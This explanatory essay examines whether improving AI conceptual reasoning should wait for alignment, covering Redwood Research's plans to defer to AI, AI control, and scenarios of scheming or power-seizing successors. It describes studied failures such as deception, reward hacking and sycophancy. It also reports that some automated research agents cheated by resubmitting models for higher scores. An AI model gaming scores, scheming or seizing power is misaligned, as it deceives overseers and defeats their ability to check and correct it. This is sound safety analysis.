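# Whether work to improve AI's judgment should wait for progress on alignment

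## What epistemic work on AI is, and why its timing is disputed

Epistemic work on artificial intelligence aims to help AI systems, or the people who use them, form accurate beliefs and make sound judgments. Some of it concerns everyday reliability, such as whether a chatbot flatters its user. The disputed part concerns conceptual reasoning, which deals with questions that no practical experiment, proof or agreed method can settle, so progress comes from argument. These include much of philosophy, many questions of long-range strategy, and many questions about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Some researchers want AI to get better at such questions because they hope it can help them address the risks of AI itself. Others fear that AI systems would gain this skill before anyone can trust them.

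Ben Goldhaber, a writer on AI safety, has argued that AI advisers with good epistemics would warn people against an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems faster than anyone can steer. Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* explains "good epistemics" roughly as the consistent use of reliable methods for finding out what is true, without self-deception. In a short exchange with Goldhaber in 2026, Wei Dai, who also writes on AI safety, asked whether anyone could achieve good epistemics in fields where data are scarce without greatly raising general AI capabilities. If not, Dai asked, how could the people working on it make sure that they did not succeed before the world was ready in other ways, including on alignment?

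Goldhaber agreed that good epistemics would not outpace general capability without deliberate effort, and he suggested three approaches. Developers could change how models are trained so that they no longer need so much data. They could invest heavily in collecting data and feedback on fuzzy reasoning. Or they could build scaffolding around existing models, meaning software and procedures, such as structured debate, that get better judgment from systems with uneven abilities.

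These approaches bear on Dai's worry differently. A model that learned philosophy from as few examples as a person needs would presumably learn most other things from few examples too, a prospect Dai had already called scary. Curated feedback on philosophical argument seems less likely to spill over into other abilities, though Goldhaber had no examples ready. Scaffolding doesn't change the model, and Goldhaber thought it less likely to raise model capabilities directly. But in his reply he explained only how epistemics could get ahead, and left open what anyone should do if it gets ahead too soon.

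### Why models lag where nobody can check the answer

The exchange depends on how developers train current models. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers (often RLVR, for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards"), a model attempts a mathematics or coding problem many times, a program tests each attempt, and training makes the kind of reasoning that passed more likely. Because no person has to read the attempts, developers can repeat this process as often as their computing budget allows. Models need that repetition because, as Dai pointed out, they learn far less from each example than people do. They can overtake people in games, mathematics and code, where enough examples are available, but they fall behind in philosophy and long-range strategy.

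*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) also says that models typically do worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics, because training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback. It cites a 2026 risk report by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI. METR found AI agents exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify and many approaches take little effort to try, but significantly worse than human experts in judgment and reliability.

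A proof checker for a formal language such as Lean goes through a proof step by step and accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before. It gives the same result each time and takes very little computation. No program can test whether a proposal written by a model for keeping some future, much more capable AI honest would work, and a trial on today's models may reveal little about the system the proposal is for. Someone has to read the argument, find its weakest step and decide how much that weakness matters, and a second reader may well disagree.

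Cooper and colleagues, at the safety organisation Redwood Research and the AI developer Anthropic, found out how much labour such judging takes when they rated arguments rather than deciding whose conclusions were right. Their collection, LMCA, contains 1,461 arguments against positions taken in 560 short texts, on subjects from decision theory to AI risk. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments. For about 50 of them, four to six people gave independent ratings, then spent seven to eight hours in total discussing the results. This produced 2,140 ratings, while a proof checker could return as many verdicts in an afternoon without any noise. Because human ratings are noisy, the researchers estimate that even a model judging as well as possible would score only about 85 out of 100.

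Checkability is a matter of degree, though, as forecasting shows. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, sorts forecasts by how long it takes to learn the answer. For tomorrow's news, AI systems could write the questions, make the predictions and look up the results themselves, so data would be plentiful. For events one to twelve months away there would be less data, but perhaps enough to learn which styles of reasoning tend to do well. For events more than a year away, a developer would have no results to train on and would depend on human feedback. Forethought suggests that researchers use the middle range to find out which kinds of argument lead people to the truth, then apply those lessons to the long range in a form that people can understand.

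Dai (2026), in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, notes that high-level strategy, like philosophy, has sparse feedback and depends on human evaluation. He thinks it may still be much easier to train, because the target is clearer and because it extends low-level and mid-level strategy, which are easier to train.

Whether developers can improve models' judgment without also improving their other skills depends largely on why models lag. If they lag because they learn inefficiently, the remedy is a more efficient learner, which would be better at nearly everything. If they lag mainly because nobody has collected enough good judgments of arguments, someone could collect them and perhaps leave other skills roughly unchanged. But even a method that looks narrow can have broad effects. Training on checkable answers gets its feedback from fields such as mathematics and code,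 yet Tillman (2026) judges in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that the long written reasoning this training produced has likely sped up the general progress of AI. This is only one precedent, and the method had far better feedback than philosophy can offer, but it is a reason not to assume that an improvement will stay in the field where developers trained the model.

### Training, measuring and building tools

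"Improving AI's epistemics" can mean quite different activities, and the risk of bad timing depends on which one is meant.

Training changes the model itself. A developer might have models forecast events they have not seen and reinforce whatever improves their accuracy, or train them on feedback from skilled forecasters, policy analysts and strategy researchers. Forethought also includes research on scalable oversight in this category, which covers methods for supervising AI work that people could not fully check unaided. Training carries the clearest risk of a capabilities externality, where work motivated by safety unintentionally advances dangerous or general capabilities.

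Measuring a model's judgment does not change the model. The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines three tests, with LMCA making up 60 percent of the score. The second test, ACCoRD, measures inconsistency. One copy of a model estimates the probability of some claim A, another copy estimates the probability that A and B are both true, and a higher second number counts as a fault. This standard comes from logic alone, so nobody needs to know whether A is true. The third, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which an agent faces accurate predictions of its own behaviour or deals with near copies of itself. Two experts in this area of philosophy were able to agree on an answer key.

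Even so, measuring affects the pace of progress. Forethought groups it with training because a good benchmark inspires other people to beat it, possibly for years. A developer could also use the same set of ratings to score a model or to train one. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, for example, offers other researchers about 500 of more than a thousand critiques that Cooper and her co-workers had rated on seven criteria, including strength, correctness and "dead weight". Whether this effect on progress counts for or against measuring depends on whether one wants AI to be capable of conceptual reasoning soon or later.

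The remaining kind of work is providing tools for people, such as systems that help a government office think through a threat, or an independent body that publishes reports on how truthful popular AI systems are. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, model quality was the central bottleneck two years earlier, but many useful tools could probably now run on current models. If that is right, toolmakers can do a lot of good without making any model smarter, though model quality would still limit how good the tools can become.

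The claim that any of this work is *differential* needs a comparison, and Forethought supplies several. One compares AI's ability to persuade people of true things with its ability to persuade them of anything, true or false. Another compares how much of an AI system's knowledge its developers can use for their own purposes with how much the system can use for its own. The comparison most relevant to timing is between understanding the world (forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy, philosophy) and building new technology (coding, biological research, AI research itself).

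Forethought gives four reasons for thinking that the ability to understand and the ability to build can diverge. Building usually has better empirical feedback and is easier to model mathematically. It also divides more easily into specialised parts, whereas understanding requires drawing on a lot of messy material from many disciplines. Finally, building is less political, so political bias does less damage. Forethought acknowledges exceptions to all four reasons and only suspects that favouring understanding is good. Alignment research is hard to place in either category because it needs working code and experiments as well as judgment about systems that do not exist yet.

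### Ready for which AI?

Dai's question depends on what "before we're ready for it" means. Developers have alignment readiness for a given level of AI capability when they can justifiably trust systems at that level to pursue intended goals. Any claim about readiness has to specify the level, because developers might be ready for AI of roughly human ability and nowhere near ready for superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human minds. People can still check a fair share of the work of a roughly human-level system and follow most of its reasoning, but they cannot count on doing either with a superintelligence.

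Dai's essay on strategic competence, meaning skill at judging which large-scale courses of action are wise, depends on this gap. He addresses readers who are fairly confident about aligning near-human-level AI but worry about superintelligence, or about philosophical problems that the transition to it will raise. He argues that these readers have a reason to make near-human-level systems better strategists. They might recognise that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, is too dangerous for now, and might help people stop it. He warns that the effort could backfire if the near-human-level systems are not aligned, since better strategy would make it easier for them to take over.

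The demand that epistemic work wait for alignment can therefore mean two things. Waiting until developers can trust near-human-level AI is a coherent policy, because that trust would make the AI's advice worth having. Waiting until they can align superintelligence would defeat much of the purpose, since many supporters want AI's help with that very task. But even for the first, more modest condition, there is no agreed test of when it has been met. And if better conceptual reasoning also makes a model better at AI research, epistemic work will bring forward the next level of AI capability, for which developers are less ready.

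### An older argument about order

The idea that people should pay attention to the order in which technologies arrive is older than today's AI. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term in its title to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means that humanity should slow the development of dangerous technologies and speed up those that enhance safety. Later writers extended it to "differential intellectual progress", which covers ideas as well as inventions. Brian Tomasik, for example, tentatively suggested advancing the social sciences faster than technology.

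Bostrom considered a similar question in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked what would happen if people raised human intelligence, perhaps by biological means, before advanced AI arrives. More intelligent scientists would build AI sooner, but they would also make faster progress on controlling it. Bostrom observed that an intervention that sped up everything by the same factor would change only the timing of events, so the effect of enhancement depends on whether it speeds up some processes more than others. He leaned towards thinking that it would help, because controlling a superintelligence requires foresight and cannot be left to trial and error, and a more intelligent population would have more foresight.

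The argument applies only partly to AI. People broadly understand the motives of other people who become wiser, whereas making an AI system wiser improves the judgment of something whose motives are in doubt.

A project achieves differential acceleration if it brings a safety-relevant skill forward by more months (*s*) than it brings dangerous capability forward (*d*). The skill's lead over the danger then grows by *s* − *d*. With invented figures of six months for *s* and two for *d*, researchers gain four more months of AI help before the danger arrives. But legislation, treaties, slower kinds of human research and anything else that moves at calendar speed lose two months, so a project can improve the order in which technologies arrive and still leave less time before the dangerous one. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* treats better ordering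 and more time as separate benefits, since more time lets efforts already under way, including norms and governance, get further before a dangerous technology arrives.

### Five positions on what to do

The main views differ over how large *s* and *d* are, and over whether *d* is even the cost that matters most.

Cooper and colleagues, with others at Redwood Research, want to improve AI's conceptual reasoning ahead of its other skills. They expect that once models can do risk-reducing work as well as human experts, AI could produce far more of it than people do unaided. It would then matter a great deal how early models reach that level relative to high-risk capabilities.

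Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, is among those who worry about "slop", work that looks right but is wrong. One can favour reducing such errors even if doing so speeds up AI progress, on the grounds that safety research built on them would fail no matter how much time researchers had.

On the opposing side, *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps current AI safe. It holds that today's models are already somewhat misaligned, and that their poor reasoning helps keep the misalignment from turning into scheming, the deliberate and concealed pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Those who would hold back could instead work on securing computing power and access to models for automated safety research. A reader of *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant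 capabilities* proposed this, arguing that these needs are more certain and carry fewer risks of this kind.

Dai proposes making near-human-level AI strategically competent enough to advise a pause and assist with it. This proposal shares a method with Redwood's but has a different aim, because its success would delay more powerful AI.

The last position focuses on building tools for people, largely with existing models. It depends least on progress in alignment, but its weakness is that better-informed people might not act on what they learn.

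## The case for improving conceptual reasoning ahead of other skills

The case for working on conceptual reasoning first starts from a forecast by Cooper and colleagues that expert-level AI will far outproduce people in work on AI risk. If they are right, how soon AI becomes good enough at this work matters more than most of what people write before then, provided this happens before AI gains high-risk capabilities. If a model becomes a good safety researcher a year before it becomes dangerous, people have a year to use its help, but they get little help if both happen in the same month.

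Making models better at everything would do little to put safety work ahead of the danger, because the danger would arrive sooner too. So the Redwood team looks for skills that safety work needs and that developers would otherwise neglect. Cooper and colleagues mention reasoning about how to govern and align AI, and about how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation involving AI, such as two systems bargaining for rival states and causing a conflict neither state wanted. Much of this work is conceptual, and training on checkable answers gives it no direct feedback. An effort aimed at conceptual reasoning might therefore speed up safety work more than it speeds up anything else.

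The claim that conceptual reasoning is neglected is the weakest step in the argument. Models' scores on the team's own index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so ordinary training is clearly improving the skill. The argument can still hold, because it requires only that conceptual reasoning arrive later than it could, relative to the capabilities that make AI dangerous. But the faster the skill improves by default, the less a special effort adds, while its risks stay the same. In the essay that williawa set out to rebut, the Redwood team calls the possibility of accelerating scheming "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", though they expect the gain for safety to be larger.

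### Deferring to the weakest AI that can do the job

The order in which AI gains skills matters most if people plan to eventually stop checking its work. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes such a plan. Under full deference, AI systems would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, make the strategic decisions, and handle threats from outside the project, such as rival AI developers and terrorists. People would keep the longer-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth.

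Redwood Research sees this as a plan for bad circumstances. It would much rather have more time, and it warns that deferring in a rush is hugely risky. But it expects that developers who insist on making every decision themselves will fall behind as AI becomes more capable. It also expects that AI control (safeguards that would hold even if the AI were working against its developers) will stop being feasible at some level of capability.

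Even if developers will have to defer to some AI system, they can choose which one. Redwood Research favours a system only slightly more capable than the job requires, and probably no more capable than top human experts. A weaker system is less likely to be scheming. People can oversee its work more easily, which should make it easier to train an AI that really tries to do hard-to-check tasks well. Developers also have a better chance of containing it during training, and it would do less damage if someone stole it.

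Redwood Research argues that a smarter AI would finish only somewhat sooner, because AI of roughly expert ability would already be very fast, perhaps more than thirty times as fast as a person, and people would be the slow part. If people need three months to make deference safe, and the AI then has twenty months' worth of human work to do, everything takes four months at twenty times human speed and slightly over three at five hundred times. The smarter system saves about one month in four, but people have to trust something they understand less well. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part was taking.

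The mix of skills matters so much because of the preference for weaker systems. If AI reaches expert level in coding and experiments next year, and in strategic and philosophical judgment two years after that, a developer who needs all of these skills has to wait for the judgment. By then the system is far beyond human experts at the rest. Redwood Research worries especially about opaque reasoning, which a model does without writing it down, because more of it could make severe misalignment more likely to go undetected. Bringing judgment forward by a year would let the developer defer earlier and to a weaker system, with more time left before other dangers arrive.

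This argument is better than the one about labour alone, because better conceptual reasoning not only gives safety work a useful early start but also lets people hand the work over to a safer kind of AI. It is also fairly narrow. Redwood Research sees little value, at least for now, in making models more useful in general, since that would clearly speed up AI progress. It accepts that even work on the skills it wants might speed up progress somewhat.

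The argument fails, however, if good judgment cannot be improved separately from other skills. Expertise in fields with little data may require an AI to learn from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts do. Such an AI could also train on far more material than any person sees in a lifetime, and might quickly become superhuman at almost everything. Then no weak AI would have good enough judgment to defer to. Redwood Research tentatively thinks that deference does not require such efficient learning, because AI can compensate with more data and other advantages, but it calls the matter unclear. It also suggests that the problem might be avoidable if efficient learning took enormous amounts of computation, because an AI could then use it for the few tasks that need it but not to become superhuman at everything.

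For a while, people could also make up for a skill that AI lacks. If AI can do everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until later systems can take over. Redwood Research allows for this but expects human thinking to become too slow before long. If people can supply the judgment for another generation or two of AI, there is much less reason to rush to improve models' judgment.

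### Deference-goodness and its tax

Redwood Research uses the term *deference-goodness* for improvements that make AI more effective and better aligned on the key tasks people would defer to it on, beyond what gains in general capability would bring anyway. These tasks include aligning the next generation of AI, buying time and making strategic choices. The term excludes work that is useful only for reducing the risk of severe misalignment, such as scheming.

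Deference-goodness consists of broad alignment and a capability profile. Broad alignment means that the AI pursues what people want even on huge, open-ended tasks that differ greatly from anything people could check in training. The capability profile covers messy conceptual work, anticipating safety problems, and deciding well where feedback is poor. Work on conceptual reasoning improves the capability profile, but it does little for an AI that could reason well about alignment and doesn't try to.

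Nobody expects the first systems to be perfectly aligned or perfectly wise. The hope is that an AI which is good enough will make its successors better aligned and wiser than itself, and that they will do the same in turn. Redwood Research calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference", as a ball will roll to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere inside the rim. An older version of the idea held that a sufficiently corrigible AI, meaning one willing enough to let people correct it, would help people make it more corrigible still. Deferring to an AI requires more than this willingness, because a well-meaning AI could still push capabilities too far ahead of alignment and build a successor that seizes power.

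Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach. People cannot effectively check the results of work to make further deference go well, and the AI may not be able to measure how well deferring to it would go either. It might then spend far too little effort on improving this, or far too much. If there is no basin, people could hand over other tasks to AI but not the task of making AI more trustworthy, and they would need a different long-term plan.

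The *deference-goodness tax* is the research effort needed to keep AI of a given capability in the basin, as a share of the effort needed to reach that capability. At 10 percent, the extra effort is minor. At 1,000 percent, developers would need ten times as much effort to keep the AI fit for deference as to make it capable. Redwood Research expects the tax to vary as capability grows, and eventually to become small as researchers find methods that scale. It also suspects that this work depends more on thinking, and less on computing power, than capabilities research does, which would lower the tax once AI makes thinking abundant. The total effort needed before then could be substantial.

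Such a tax uses up a developer's lead. Suppose a developer who ignored safety would need *T* months to get through a period of rapid AI self-improvement. With a constant safety tax *t* drawn from the same resources, the same progress takes *T*(1 + *t*) months. A rival who ignores safety, starts *L* months later and also needs *T* months finishes at *T* + *L*. The careful developer therefore stays ahead only if *tT* is smaller than *L*. If *T* is three months, a one-month lead covers a tax of up to 33 percent, and a 100 percent tax uses up a three-month lead.

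When the tax varies, its timing matters as well as its total. If those three months were divided into one-month stages with invented taxes of 150, 30 and 10 percent, the total delay would be 1.9 months. The first stage would account for 1.5 of those months, so a developer with a one-month lead would lose it before the second stage began. Good conceptual reasoning at the moment of deference would help most when the tax is highest at the start, because it would reduce that early delay. The lead can also change. Redwood Research points out that the AI systems could gain time by coordinating with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them, by arguing for new policies, or by giving other developers better methods for deference.

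Redwood Research puts the chance that the AI systems manage the risks after a good start at more than 90 percent, with a question mark after the figure. The estimate assumes a small or moderate lead, such as one month, which at thirty times human speed would give each copy of an AI two and a half years of thinking time. It also makes larger assumptions about the start, because the essay mostly treats scheming, data poisoning, and models that behave differently when they notice a test as problems that someone has solved separately. If the chance of a good start were only 50 percent, a 90 percent chance of success afterwards would give the whole plan a 45 percent chance. A good start requires both the absence of scheming and the judgment that work on conceptual reasoning is supposed to provide, but that work might also make scheming more likely.

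Redwood Research suggests that AI's judgment should match that of top human experts in safety research. Although these experts disagree strongly about what to do, Redwood Research guesses that their level is good enough, partly because AI systems could pursue several strategies at once and partly because evidence from experiments can clarify many of the disagreements. The second reason is in tension with the case for improving conceptual reasoning first, because skill in argument matters less when experiments can settle more of the questions.

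### How much of the work is conceptual

METR reported a shortfall in agents' judgment for February and March 2026, which fits the Redwood team's picture but is far from showing that conceptual reasoning is the bottleneck. An agent can show poor judgment by trusting a test it should have rerun, and fixing that would not make it better at philosophy. Developers also have commercial reasons to fix unreliable agents. Redwood Research itself expects ordinary commercial incentives to at least partly address many of the difficulties in making AI fit to defer to, probably including some of the hardest.

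Even with these weaknesses, AI can already do a good deal of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents the job of reducing ten well-known failures in small open models. These included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (caving in to a user's stated belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success while ignoring what the user wanted). The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

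For each failure, four agents first surveyed published research. A separate group of five agents then worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, received a score and posted it for the rest of its group to read. The group repeated this for up to 48 hours.

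Each method was scored by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one it closed. A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 would have closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. The best methods closed between 26 percent of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96 percent, for reward hacking, with 82 percent for deception. The methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The three smallest gains were on sycophancy, concealing uncertainty and hallucination, which are all failures to convey accurately what is true or known. But the tests and models differed from one failure to another, so this pattern may mean little.

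The improvements may have come with losses in general skills. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged these skills, but they used too few questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

As a human baseline, 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people could not see a score and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. A fairer reading is that many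 cheap trials can make up for a lack of experience on problems like these. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that began from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

The agents got these results mainly by applying and combining work that people had already published. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used one known approach, which trains a model on its own answers that do not flatter the user. On power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In a single trial on sycophancy, leaving out the survey of published research cut the share of the gap closed from 29 to 21 percent. None of this required a conceptual advance, because people had already worked out what sycophancy is, how to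 measure it and what training might reduce it.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Having a model improve the alignment of a slightly more capable one is a small part of what Redwood Research hopes for from the basin. But in this trial people decided in advance what would count as an improvement, whereas people who defer to AI would eventually leave much of that decision to it.

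Agents have also made progress on a problem that sounds more conceptual. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it, which resembles the problem people would face in supervising AI smarter than themselves. Anthropic reports that nine agents closed 97 percent of the gap to a model trained on correct answers, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The agents could do this because someone had devised a numerical score for the problem. They did not have to judge whether that score reveals much about people supervising a superintelligence, which is a question that no score could have settled.

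These studies weaken the claim that safety research in general must wait for better conceptual reasoning, since a sizeable class of it needs only good tests, computing time and existing models. But they also suggest that conceptual work will limit progress on the rest. Suppose conceptual work takes a fifth of safety research hours, and AI makes all the other work thirty times faster. By Amdahl's law, safety research as a whole becomes about 4.4 times faster, and conceptual work takes up nearly nine tenths of the remaining time. If conceptual work takes only a twentieth of the hours to begin with, the whole becomes about twelve times faster. Much of the disagreement about how urgent conceptual reasoning is is about the size of this share, for which neither study gives a figure.

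The share may well grow. Chen and colleagues point out that when a new failure appears in frontier models, agents have nothing to optimise until someone recognises it and works out how to measure it. Other failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, which makes it impractical to try hundreds of remedies. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability. They chose measurable failures partly because an automated researcher is safer to use where an objective test can show whether a remedy works. Even so, they found that 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Where flawed human judgment is the only check, an automated researcher's errors can pass unnoticed.

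## The case for reducing convincing errors even if AI progress speeds up

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that unnoticed errors are the most likely route to catastrophe. In his story, a developer has early transformative AI, which has roughly human ability and greatly speeds up research, work on aligning the superintelligence that will follow. The AI produces slop, work that looks right but isn't. Nobody can build a superintelligence to test the proposal without risking everyone's life, and the developer's alignment team, which has only worked on weaker systems, believes it has a solution. The developer then speeds up recursive self-improvement, and nobody notices the mistake in time. The early AI in this story isn't scheming, so safeguards against a hostile AI wouldn't prevent the disaster.

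Abram Demski found the story plausible, and it led him to question the common habit among safety researchers of sorting research into "capabilities" and "safety" and keeping quiet about anything that advances capabilities. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski (2025) argues that capabilities and safety researchers share an interest in eliminating convincing errors. He concludes that people worried about safety should consider working on the problem and publishing what they find, even though the results would almost surely advance capabilities in general. He calls the argument conjectural and asks for objections, and he received some.

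Redwood Research's case holds only if the work brings safety-relevant skill forward by more than it brings danger forward. Demski thinks this comparison leaves out too much. Any path to extinction passes through many earlier mistakes by people and AI, and he expects less sloppy AI to help everybody make fewer of them. On this view, a project could be worth doing even if it brought danger forward by as much as AI's help with safety, because it would make a fatal mistake less likely along the way.

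### Convincing before correct

Demski's evidence was his own experience of using models for mathematical research in early 2025. When he described a technical problem and asked for a solution, he got an answer that looked plausible, but close reading showed that one step assumed what the answer was supposed to prove. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs briefly fooled him. OpenAI's o1 seemed better, in that he needed longer to find the errors.

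Demski found this pattern odd. Most published proofs consist of valid steps, so a model that had learned from them ought to write valid steps and sometimes fail to reach the conclusion. Instead, the models reached the conclusion by cheating. He suspects that training rewards answers for seeming right, and that convincingness therefore improves faster than truthfulness. He had watched a software developer try a tool that was supposed to build whole applications. The developer first said it was like magic, but became steadily less excited over the next few hours, having apparently started with the kind of simple example the tool handled well. Demski expects the faults in later tools to go unnoticed for days or weeks, and eventually for months or years.

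Demski would like models to be coherent in a broad sense, which he illustrates with four properties. A model should use what it knows in every context where it matters. Its values should carry over in the same way, so that what it can say about human morality also affects how it writes code. It should prefer reasons to rationalisations, which in mathematics means giving up a conclusion it can reach only through an invalid step. And it should know the limits of its knowledge. He points out that a language model produces a single set of probabilities for the next piece of text, which gives it no natural way to separate doubt about the facts from doubt about how to word them.

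One commenter thought these were basic skills of good researchers and needed no grand theory. The commenter also guessed that if someone built tests for them and enough money was at stake, AI would beat the tests within a year or two. If so, commercial developers might build these skills into AI without help from safety researchers.

### What logical induction would add

Demski turns to logical induction for a theory of good reasoning. Logical induction deals with uncertainty about things that follow from what one already knows. A person can know how to calculate the digits of pi and still be unsure what the trillionth digit is, because working it out takes time.

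Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain the idea as a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). Each statement in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's beliefs are the prices, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent, and anyone may buy or sell at that price. Very roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it over time while risking only a limited amount and using a strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast.

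A trader can profit from inconsistent beliefs. Suppose the reasoner prices a claim A at 40 cents and the joint claim "A and B" at 50 cents, the kind of fault the ACCoRD test is meant to detect. A trader can sell a share of "A and B", buy a share of A and keep the 10 cents. If the joint claim turns out true, the payouts on the two shares cancel out, and if only A is true, the trader gains another dollar. The reasoner has to correct its prices to stop such a trader from getting endlessly richer.

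The proofs in *Logical Induction* (2016) follow the same pattern. If the price of a provable statement stayed a fixed amount below $1 forever, a trader could keep buying it and make roughly that amount every day, without limit, so the price must approach $1. In the long run the beliefs settle and become consistent, with probability 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. Demski's earlier method also had consistent beliefs in the limit. The main attraction of logical induction is that its beliefs become reasonable early, often before the reasoner has found a proof.

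Demski likes that this process comes with guarantees, which today's reasoning models lack. He says it is plausible that people could use its ideas to improve those models, but he gives no method. The guarantees also fall short of what he wants from them. They rule out only unlimited losses, so a logical inductor can still be badly wrong on the day someone needs its advice. They also concern formal statements. "This plan will keep a superintelligence honest" is not one, and no proof will ever settle it the way a proof settles a theorem. Demski calls logical induction a formal sketch of how to do philosophy well, but he leaves the defence of that claim for another time.

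### One advance, kept secret or published

To show what he thinks is at stake, Demski imagines that someone invents a technique he calls "belief propagation", which gets a language model to use what it knows in almost every context where that knowledge applies.

In World A, the inventor keeps the technique secret to avoid speeding up AI. Two years later a future model, GPT-7, devises inadequate but superhumanly convincing safety measures, which become the standard approach. If the inventor publishes the technique at that point, hardly anyone notices. Developers rely on the measures while building a few more generations of AI, the resulting superintelligence turns out to be a schemer, and everyone dies.

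In World B, the inventor publishes the technique immediately, and it replaces current ways of training models to reason. Two years later, GPT-7 assesses its own safety proposals realistically, and good arguments beat bad ones far more often. AI progress is faster overall but significantly safer.

Demski admits that the technique is unrealistically good. The comparison also favors publishing because GPT-7 arrives after two years in both worlds, even though he says progress is faster in World B. If publication brought GPT-7 forward by a year, people would have half as long to prepare for it. World A also assumes that nobody else discovers the technique in the meantime.

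As a middle course, a reader suggested that the inventor could share the idea with a few trusted people, demonstrate on small models that it makes AI at least ten times more efficient, and take it to the leading developers once they are seriously trying to align AI and have perhaps two to eight months before competition forces them to press ahead. Demski thought this would fail because training runs keep getting more expensive, which makes it harder for an outsider to show anything impressive, so anyone who hopes to persuade the big developers eventually should start early. Neither had evidence about how developers treat outsiders who approach them late, and the response probably depends on how dramatic the demonstration is.

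Demski also compares AI developers to an incautious teenager who is always running and will eventually run off a cliff. Someone could give the teenager magic sneakers that increase running speed but also improve reactions, eyesight and even wisdom. Demski finds the choice difficult. He would give the teenager the sneakers if the goal is to maximize the chance of reaching adulthood. He would withhold them if the goal is to maximize the expected length of the teenage years, or if the teenager has no chance of reaching adulthood with or without them.

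The analogy makes the trade-off clear, but it assumes that nobody can get the teenager to slow down. If parents are on their way, a few more minutes at the old speed could help more than better reactions. One commenter similarly argued that time is precious, and that developers looking for reasons to feel safe will find plenty without AI's help. The shoes also give wisdom to the person who decides where to run, while a wiser AI can only advise people who may ignore it.

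### Whether an AI that errs less is just a stronger AI

The sharpest objection in the discussion came from Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety at the research organisation Astera. He agrees that some projects, such as the LessWrong forum's JargonBot tool, help safety while hardly affecting danger, but he doubts that reducing slop is one of them. He thinks today's AI falls short of dangerous superintelligence mainly because it can't form coherent and correct understandings of complicated things in any field, an ability that is more or less the opposite of slop. Getting better AI help with safety a day sooner would then also bring the danger a day closer. If that tradeoff were worthwhile, he remarks, alignment researchers could get the same benefit without any work by hibernating for six months and waking up to more helpful models.

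Another comment treats "AI that produces slop" as almost a synonym for "AI that doesn't work very well". On that reading, Demski's proposal amounts to building extremely powerful AI as soon as possible so that it can solve alignment. The same reading casts doubt on Wentworth's story, because an AI that produces slop about safety should also produce slop about how to improve itself, and so wouldn't lead to anything very powerful.

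Demski replies that an idea for improving AI has immediate effects, which developers can test quickly, and long-term effects, which they can't. Ideas that fail immediately do little harm because developers discard them. The dangerous ones appear to work and cause trouble much later. Models can also train on the immediate effects, so they may become very good at judging those while remaining poor at judging long-term ones. Because some capability gains also do hidden long-term harm, Demski deliberately avoids saying that capabilities are easy to check and alignment is hard. On his account, AI could improve itself for quite some time without anyone having fixed slop.

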